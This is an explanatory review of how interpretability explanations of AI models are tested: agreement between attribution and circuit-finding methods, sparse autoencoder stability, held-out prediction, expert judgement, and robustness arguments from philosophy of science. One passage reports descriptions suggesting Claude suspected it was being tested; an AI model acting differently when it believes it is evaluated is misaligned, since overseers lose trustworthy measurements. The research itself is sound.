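# Testing interpretability explanations: agreement between methods, prediction on held-out cases, and expert judgement

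## What is an explanation of a model, and what would make it right?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out how a trained model produces its outputs. Engineers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that the procedure adjusts. A model can therefore translate a contract or turn down a loan without anyone, including its makers, being able to explain how it reached that result.

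Interpretability research produces explanations, which are claims about what inside a model produces some behaviour or what a part of the model represents. Researchers rarely have known correct answers to check these claims against, so they instead test whether independent methods give the same explanation, whether it predicts what happens in cases not used to form it, and whether experts judge it correct.

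These questions have started to matter in practice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its old aim of fully reverse-engineering models and towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is finding out why a model misbehaved, and a wrong explanation would lead developers to fix the wrong thing.

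### Inside a language model

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list in a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. They change with every input, while the model's weights are fixed after training.

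Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Neurons work on each position separately, and each computes a single number from the running list at that position. Heads and neurons all add their results to this list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a sum, in which the activation at any layer equals the starting list plus everything the components have added so far. Because the activation is a sum, it is reasonable to talk about the contribution of one part.

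Neurons would be the obvious thing to explain if each stood for one concept. A neuron can fairly be labelled "blue" if it is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are patterns in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that correspond to one concept. Researchers still disagree about how far single neurons fall short. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search could steer a model about as well as trained methods.

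A label for one part of a model does not explain how the model performs a task. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that they claim carries out the task. In the best-known example, a model continues a repeated sequence: given A B C A B, it tends to predict C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the next layer attends to the position containing that information and copies C from it.

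### Where explanations come from

Attribution methods score how much each input or internal part contributed to an output. If a model has classed a film review as hostile, such a method might produce a heat map with "tedious" in dark red. Many attribution methods calculate how much the output would change if each input changed by a tiny amount. The scores indicate which inputs mattered, but not what the model did with them. Barez and colleagues also report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's weights, which is a problem for a method meant to describe the model.

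A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, since activations can carry information from earlier processing that no later step uses. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by memorising. Researchers usually control for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. They learn very little from a probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones.

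A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both error in rebuilding the original activation and the use of too many features. Common settings allow between 32 and 150 features, out of thousands, to be active at a time. The features have no names, so a person or a language model labels each one after looking at the passages where it is most active. An SAE explanation can therefore be wrong because of the feature, the label, or both.

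Circuit discovery automates the search for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. One well-known procedure, ACDC, works backwards from the output through the model's internal connections. It replaces the value passing along each connection with the value from a different input, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The remaining connections form the circuit. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

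The newest source of explanations is text written by a language model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models, together called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One turns an activation into a description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English prompts with foreign-language replies. But training directly rewards a description only for how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, not for being true. A description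 of a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, may name a king the passage never mentions.

### Faithful and plausible

That invented king would fool a reader who had not seen the passage. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this problem. An explanation is faithful if it is true of how the model works, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

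An explanation can also be useful without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would judge the model's answers better with this program than without it, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

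An explanation simplifies the model, so it will not match the model on some inputs. Anyone who requires perfect faithfulness can refute any explanation by finding such an input. Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and regions of input.

Even this graded question is hard to answer, because "the right answer" could refer to the outcome or to the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the factors that really determine an outcome from the factors a model uses to predict it. Repayment records can show a lender what makes borrowers default, but not which factors the lender's model uses, which is what an explanation of the model is about. People also can't write down the correct explanations to mark others against, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, if they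 understood the model well enough to do that, they wouldn't need an explanation.

Inspecting the explanation more closely doesn't solve this problem. If a heat map for a photograph of a bird highlights the branch, either the model is using the branch or the heat map is wrong. A viewer cannot confidently tell which, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. Some evaluations use explanations from earlier research as the answer key, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that these can themselves be subjective or incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met the problem when their descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested, because they could not observe such a suspicion directly. They rewrote the test inputs to look more realistic, and the descriptions then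 mentioned testing less often, as one would expect if the descriptions were tracking something real.

The exception is a planted answer, a mechanism or trait that researchers build into a model so that they can mark explanations right or wrong. Models in ordinary use have no planted answer.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers usually get firmer evidence by intervening on the model. In ablation, they neutralise a part of the model to see what changes. They replace the part's activations with zeros or, slightly better, with their average over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If this disrupts the behaviour being studied, the part mattered to it.

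It may have mattered for a dull reason, though. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To do so it has to register that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that ruins the answer could have hit any of these. Patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with those from a carefully chosen second prompt:

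1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one part with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other part of interest.

Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets beginners move activations from one prompt into another by dragging. In their demonstration, moving one activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum is enough to change the answer to "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so a shift in the answer points to parts of the model that deal with the landmark's identity.

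The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying activations from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the part is necessary. If either of two heads can supply an answer, spoiling one does nothing because the other can still supply the answer, and a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that neither head matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in real models that take over when a researcher disables the main one, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

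A positive result shows that changing a part changes the behaviour, but not what job the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and uses the zebra finch as a comparison. Suddenly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had upset other regions downstream, so the disrupted song was poor evidence that the silenced region produces song. Similarly, if patching a head changes a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the head might retrieve the city, or it might only pass the landmark's name to another part that does. Hu and colleagues propose stating the supposed job precisely enough to imply which later quantities should change and which should not.

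The result has also been shown only for the prompts tested, and a patched activation may not fit with the model's other activations, leaving the model in a state it would never reach by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence about a circuit, including evidence that the effect carries over to held-out examples.

### The three checks on a loan model

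A bank might use a model that reads application forms, with fields such as income, debts, occupation and postcode, and approves or refuses each one. Suppose an analyst studies the model and reports that it relies on the applicant's postcode. The bank would want to know if this is true, because where people live often correlates with their wealth or ethnicity. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about a model's workings be falsifiable. The analyst's claim isn't falsifiable until "relies on" has a definite meaning. Here it means that replacing the postcode with another real one, while leaving the rest of the form unchanged, would often change the decision.

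Cross-method agreement is the degree to which different methods give the same explanation of the same thing. Here, the analyst might run two attribution methods and find that both rank postcode first among the fields. But the methods might agree because they share a flaw. Suppose both blank out one field at a time, and every form in the training data had a postcode while other fields were often empty. The model might refuse any form without a postcode because the training data contained no such forms, and its decision might not depend on which postcode a form contains. Even methods with no shared flaw can agree on one of several explanations that fit the model equally well.

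A prediction test needs held-out cases, which are inputs, scenarios or models set aside while the explanation was being formed. When the test measures how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's output, researchers call this simulatability. Suppose the analyst sets aside 1,000 applications, predicts refusal for those from eight poor districts and approval for the rest, and gets 900 right. The model could still be using income and ignoring postcode. As long as people in those eight districts earn less, her predictions will be about as accurate. They would fail under a distribution shift, where the inputs differ in kind from those the explanation was drawn from, for instance if the bank began lending in a city where rich and poor share the same postcodes. Swapping the postcodes on applications would expose the error sooner, so a causal test can reject an explanation that has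 passed a predictive test.

Suppose an expert, a credit officer with twenty years in the job, looks at the explanation and a few dozen decisions, and says the explanation is obviously right because lenders have always cared where people live. She has judged its plausibility, meaning whether it resembles good or familiar lending practice, and she might have accepted "relies on occupation" just as readily. She could also reject a true explanation as nonsense, for example if a quirk in the bank's old records had led the model to rely on the last character of the postcode.

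## How is agreement between methods measured, and how much of it is there?

The bank's analyst compared two attribution methods by looking at the field each ranked first. Most comparisons take more work. A method may score seven fields on a form or 300,000 neurons in a model. Researchers use several measures of agreement because two lists of scores can match in one respect and differ in another.

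### Measures and chance levels

Suppose two methods each pick the four parts of a model that matter most for some behaviour, and two of their picks are the same. Top-k overlap divides the number of shared picks by k, the number of picks each method makes, so here it is 2/4, or 0.5. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared picks by the number of different parts that either method picked, which is six, so here it is 2/6, or about 0.33.

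An overlap of 0.5 is barely better than chance here. If one method picked its four parts at random from the ten, each of the other method's picks would have a 4 in 10 chance of being among them, so the expected overlap is 0.4 (and the expected Jaccard index is 0.27). Random picking would produce two or more shared parts 55% of the time. In general, the expected overlap for k picks from n parts is k/n. With 1,000 parts, the expected overlap would be only 0.004, and two shared picks out of four would be unlikely to happen by chance.

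Circuits often differ in size, and when they do, the Jaccard index cannot reach 1. A circuit of 10 parts and a circuit of 1,000 parts score at most 0.01, even if the large one contains every part of the small one.

Rank correlation compares two methods' full rankings instead of only their top few items. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for exactly reversed orders. If one method ranks the fields on a loan form as income, debts, postcode, occupation, age, and another ranks them as debts, income, postcode, age, occupation, their rank correlation is 0.8. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers the correlation as much as a swap at the top, which is a drawback when most parts of a model have almost no effect and their order is noise.

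Sign agreement is the share of the top k parts that both methods pick and give the same sign. A part's sign is the direction in which it pushes the output. If the two methods in the ten-part example give opposite signs to one of their two shared picks, their sign agreement is 1/4.

None of these measures reflects how large the scores are. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that weights two features 0.99 and 0.01 and another that weights them 0.99 and 0.98. The models are very different, but an explanation gets the same marks against either set of weights.

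### Attribution methods on the same prediction

Several of these measures came from interviews. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies what they counted as disagreement between explanations. Of the 25, 22 routinely ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods conflict. They cared most about which features ranked highest, then about the direction and order of those features. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all (24) thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because different methods calculate different quantities.

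Krishna and colleagues then ran six attribution methods on several kinds of model. LIME and KernelSHAP make many altered copies of an input and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs. The other four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input.

One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, and the comparison used each method's top five. Overlap was higher than most of the other scores here, but it is weak evidence of agreement because any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three. The overlap therefore cannot fall below 0.6, and chance alone gives 0.71. Rank correlation, which compares the order of the features, was more informative. It was negative for more than one defendant in 14 of the 15 pairs of methods.

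Disagreement was worse on news articles, where the features were words. The comparison used the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, so random lists would overlap by about 0.25. One pair of gradient methods reached 0.61. But for most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank in both lists.

The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large segments of each picture, had an overlap of 0.95, while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely the image is divided, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so the division may not be the cause.

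On the tabular data, plain gradients repeatedly agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradients multiplied by the input repeatedly agreed with integrated gradients. The methods in each pair are closely related, and they may agree because they share a bias.

The practitioners had no good way to settle conflicts between explanations. In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason is evidence about the model. Rawal and colleagues give a more recent example of conflict, in which four methods explain the same diabetes prediction. Body mass index counts towards diabetes according to integrated gradients and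 against it according to SHAP. This single example does not show how common such conflicts are.

### Two ways of finding a circuit

Methods that analyse the model's internals disagree too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two circuit-finding methods on six tasks and five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying which of two named people receives something, reading an object's colour from a passage, and two sets of science exam questions.

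EAP-IG and RelP both estimate the effect of patching each part of the model without having to patch the parts one by one. Each method takes the difference in a part's activation between the original prompt and an altered one, then multiplies it by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that part. EAP-IG estimates this sensitivity by averaging the gradient at five points between the two prompts. RelP uses a single backward pass, with rules that keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

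Li and Subramani ran each method on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top-scoring 10% of parts for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this at two scales. At the coarse scale, the parts were components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks (an MLP block is all the neurons in one layer), and each model had between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the fine scale, the parts were single neurons, and each model had more than 229,000.

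For components, the two methods' scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, so two circuits of equal size would share a little over a third of their components. Two random circuits that each held 10% of the components would have an index of about 0.05, so the overlap is greater than chance. The methods could score components similarly and still produce different circuits. In the two Llama models, the rank correlation was between 0.39 and 0.61, but the Jaccard index could be as low as 0.15.

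The most awkward result is that EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For example, an EAP-IG circuit for addition would typically overlap more with the EAP-IG circuit for science questions than with the RelP circuit for addition.

### Agreement about the task or about the method

Psychologists have had a way to interpret a result like this since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check that a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure. If a researcher measures pupils' shyness and honesty, each with both a questionnaire and teachers' ratings, the matrix is the table of correlations between the four sets of scores.

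The two sets of shyness scores should correlate, since they are meant to measure the same trait. Campbell and Fiske also required this correlation to be higher than the one between shyness and honesty when the questionnaire measures both. If it is lower, the scores probably depend more on the questionnaire than on shyness, perhaps because some pupils tick "agree" to everything. The correlation should also be higher than the one between questionnaire shyness and teacher-rated honesty, which share neither a trait nor a method.

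In Li and Subramani's experiment, the tasks take the place of traits, and EAP-IG and RelP are the methods.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index, components | Jaccard index, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, EAP-IG against RelP | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | near 0 for most pairs |
| Different tasks, both RelP | 0.11 to 0.31, depending on model and circuit size | near 0 for most pairs |

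At the component scale EAP-IG fails the test badly. RelP roughly breaks even, since 0.23 falls inside its range for different tasks.

This can happen when a method favors one type of component, as EAP-IG does in Gemma 2 2B, so that the task has very little effect on which components are selected. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and an EAP-IG circuit for a single example is limited to 24 components. On average, at least 20 of those are MLP blocks, whatever the task. For addition, nearly all 24 are, and any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least about 0.85.

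The circuits may also overlap because the tasks really do use the same components. Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits in one Llama model. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which seems to be a general function rather than part of any particular task. Campbell and Fiske's test has the same difficulty with people, since shyness and honesty might truly go together. But shared components can't be the whole explanation, because RelP should then find them too, and the two methods would agree much more than they do.

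Li and Subramani also tested specificity by ablation. They measured how much accuracy a task lost when they switched off its own circuit, then subtracted the average loss from switching off the other tasks' circuits. This specificity gap was 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG's component circuits and 5.4 for RelP's. Removing an EAP-IG circuit usually hurt a task much more than removing a random set of similar components, but it hurt other tasks about as much as its own.

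Neuron circuits for the same task overlap less than component circuits do (0.16 against 0.23), but their overlap is better evidence of agreement about the task. The score of 0.16 is well above the overlap between different tasks, which is near zero except, understandably, between the two sets of science questions. It is also further from chance. A neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 2,200 of the model's 240,000 neurons, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005. The specificity gaps were 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP.

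The neuron circuits have a different weakness, which is low reuse. Li and Subramani measured reuse as the share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the circuit for its task. The median was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP for components, but 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons. The methods partly agree on a set of task-specific neurons, but that set covers very little of what either method finds on a typical example. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tested SAE features, which behaved much like neurons, with somewhat more reuse. All of these results come from small models giving short answers, and larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

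### Repeating one method

Two methods can also agree poorly because either one is noisy. Campbell and Fiske's matrix includes the correlation between a test and a repeat of the same test, which shows how noisy the test is. If a pupil scores as shy on Monday and outgoing on Friday, the two scores cannot both match the teacher's rating. Methods must therefore be repeatable to agree dependably, but checking repeatability does not replace comparing methods, because a biased method can give the same wrong result every time.

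Circuit discovery often gives different results when repeated. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 resampled datasets from the same set of prompts and ran circuit discovery on each. They also reworded prompts and varied settings such as how the procedure averages scores. Nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. When they calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the effect still varied widely from one prompt to the next, so approximation error doesn't account for all of the variation.

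Searching for a single circuit for a task may be a mistake if the model handles different prompts in different ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits, and recommends searching for a circuit separately for each template. It also introduces a variant of EAP-IG whose circuits overlap at least as much as EAP-IG's when the data are resampled.

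The analyst's choices can affect agreement more than the sample of prompts does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied circuit discovery to GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, each defensible and drawn from published code. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Ann gave the book to" with the right name. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04.

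That figure overstates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. By Mahale's counts, nearly a quarter of the pairs compare a circuit of 10 connections with one of at least 5,000, and such a pair cannot score above 0.002. Mahale also gives a formula for the overlap expected by chance. Two random circuits of k connections each, drawn from a total of n, have a Jaccard index of about k/(2n − k). For the median circuit, which has 200 of the model's 32,491 connections, the formula gives 0.003. The average overlap of 0.14 is about 45 times as high.

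But the circuits also lay in different parts of the model. About 48% were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, those from two different settings still lay in different regions 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. Changing the sample of prompts hardly affected these conclusions, while changing the metric for judging a circuit affected them most. An analyst who reran the procedure on new prompts with the same settings could therefore easily become overconfident in the result.

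Researchers can make explanations more repeatable by claiming less. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for finding circuits in image classifiers. The procedure includes a component only if its estimated probability of belonging to the circuit exceeds a threshold, and abstains on borderline cases. Across 40 random seeds and 100 image classes, the circuits were highly stable. This stability is useful, but the procedure is designed to produce it, so it isn't separate evidence that the circuits are correct.

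### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a cleaner test of repeatability. Researchers train an SAE twice on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. If SAEs recover the features the model uses, both runs should find the same ones.

The two networks' features come in different orders, so researchers have to match them up. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it in an activation, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds back when rebuilding the activation. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They matched encoder directions and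 decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared only 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Unshared features often had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label fitted its activity well enough that a researcher with only that SAE would have no reason to doubt it, but its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

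Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not the model's true list of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

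The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them barely affected how well the SAE rebuilt activations or how well the model predicted the next word. This held even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to account for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable features' labels tended to describe word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often stood for phrases and broader meanings.

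Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features were not random. Together they span a subspace, a region of the activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole. The subspace from one SAE described the unstable features of another almost as well as that SAE's own subspace did. Two SAEs may therefore learn different directions within the same region.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in an artificial example. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, because the unstable features' subspace has an effective size of around 60% of the full space, and two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance.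 Stronger support comes from a classifier that was trained to pick out unstable directions in one SAE and worked about as well on another.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic labels could still score well. Recurrence across seeds therefore reflects a difference between trained and random models that label scores can miss.

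How many features recur across training runs depends partly on how the SAEs are trained. An older type of SAE left only 0.3% of features unstable, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, against 89% for the standard type. More training data reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full version but shared just 2% of its features under a strict matching rule. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether another run would find the same features.

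### Attribution graphs and the cutoff

Disagreement about features also affects explanations built from them. An attribution graph maps how features in one layer influence features in a later one. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied these graphs for small Pythia models. The SAEs used keep only the highest-scoring features at each position, for instance 16 out of 32,768. Many other features narrowly miss the cutoff, so a small change can push them above it.

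Switching off one feature changed the set of selected features in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. A standard graph leaves out these changes because it includes only the features selected before the feature was switched off. In one pair of SAEs, the standard graph's median error in predicting the next layer's features was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Applying the selection rule again after the predicted change cut the error to 0.121. This correction made the graph describe the SAE more accurately, but on a grammar task the corrected values predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the standard ones did.

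The cutoff also exaggerates the disagreement between seeds. Karl Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of features from another, then tested how much of the first SAE's graph the second could reproduce. The second SAE reproduced 85% of the graph, measured by squared size, when all its features were available, and 47% when only its selected features were. Restoring the tenth of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered nearly three-quarters of the difference. Matching features one to one also understated the agreement, reproducing 22% of the whole graph where combinations of features reproduced 57%. Two SAEs can therefore contain much the same information about a model even when their selected features, compared one at a time, look quite different.

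## When is agreement evidence that an explanation is right?

Two methods can agree far more often than by chance and both be wrong. Their agreement is evidence for an explanation only if they would have been less likely to agree had the explanation been false. Measures of overlap and correlation don't show how likely the methods would have been to agree in that case.

### The argument from independence

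People usually cross-check explanations because separate methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose the bank's analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the loan model relies on postcode. She tests this explanation with a method that passes 80% of true explanations and 30% of false ones. Out of 1,000 explanations like hers, 300 would be true, and 240 of those would pass. Of the 700 false ones, 210 would also pass. An explanation that passes therefore has a 240 in 450 chance of being true, or about 53%.

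She then adds a second method with the same error rates. If the two methods err independently, they will both endorse 192 of the true explanations and 63 of the false ones, and the probability that an explanation endorsed by both is true rises to 192/255, or 0.75. If the second method makes exactly the same errors as the first, it endorses the same 450 explanations and the probability stays at 0.53.

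| What the methods report | Probability that the explanation is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| One endorses | 0.53 |
| Two endorse, and they share all their errors | 0.53 |
| Two endorse, and the second copies the first half the time | 0.61 |
| Two endorse, and their errors are independent | 0.75 |
| One endorses and one rejects, and their errors are independent | 0.25 |

A second method that copies the first method half of the time provides only about a third of the gain that an independent method would.

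*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) sets out the general rule. Each method has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it supports true explanations divided by how often it supports false ones. Here that is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the methods are independent, their ratios multiply, so support from two methods has a combined ratio of about 7.1. This raises the odds that the explanation is right from 3:7 to about 3:1.

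The rule requires the methods to be independent only among true explanations and among false ones, taken separately. Within each group, knowing one method's verdict must not help predict the other's. Across the two groups, the methods' results can still be related, just as two good thermometers agree because both respond to the temperature.

The analyst's error rates are hypothetical. Real ones are hard to obtain because researchers can measure them directly only on models with known, planted answers.

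### Robust results in other sciences

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods lead to it. The classic account is Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), written for a volume honouring Donald Campbell, whose matrix for comparing methods appeared earlier. Wimsatt took the term from the biologist Richard Levins, who had written that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

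Wimsatt compares a single long argument with several independent ones. If each of an argument's m steps independently has a probability p of error, the whole argument is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. An argument with ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, is sound only about 60% of the time. But if m independent arguments each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m. Three arguments that each fail 40% of the time will all fail only about 6% of the time.

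That 6% is not the chance that a conclusion supported by all three is false. Only 9% of false explanations are supported by both of the analyst's independent methods, but a quarter of the explanations that both methods support are false, because most of the candidates were false.

Wimsatt also describes a case where models that agreed only seemed independent. Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter, but in Wade's experiments on flour beetles, it could overpower selection between individuals. Every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each assumption made group selection look weaker.

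Agreement can also be weaker evidence when the methods share a step in their procedures. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both electron and light microscopes reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists now think that the sample preparation created it. Stegenga and Menon explain that the evidence from both kinds of microscope depended on the same preparation technique. Similarly, if two interpretability methods analyse the features of the same SAE, errors in that SAE can affect both.

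When several lines of evidence depend on the same thing, their agreement is weaker evidence, but the conclusion can still be true. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could pass traits from one strain of bacteria to another. Critics reasonably objected that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained traces of protein, but the conclusion was right.

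Stegenga and Menon also show that using different instruments and theories does not guarantee independence. In their example, half of the suspects in a murder live in La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Blond hair found at the scene raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6, and so does type A blood, but the two together lower it to 0.33. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common.

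### Ruling out rivals

Few real experiments would meet a strict standard of independence, and Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that scientists don't need them to. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then saw the same motion with pollen from other plants and with powdered minerals. These experiments had so much in common that a flaw in one would probably have affected the others.

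They were valuable anyway, because each ruled out a rival explanation. For instance, mineral particles moved too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. By the early twentieth century physicists had eliminated enough rivals to conclude that the motion came from molecules in the liquid. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured explanation predicts that the method will find the result and at least one remaining rival predicts that it won't.

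This standard is more practical for the analyst. If her two methods both blank out fields, a third method that also does so, however different its mathematics, cannot rule out the rival explanation that the model refuses forms with no postcode. Swapping one real postcode for another can rule it out, because the form still has a postcode.

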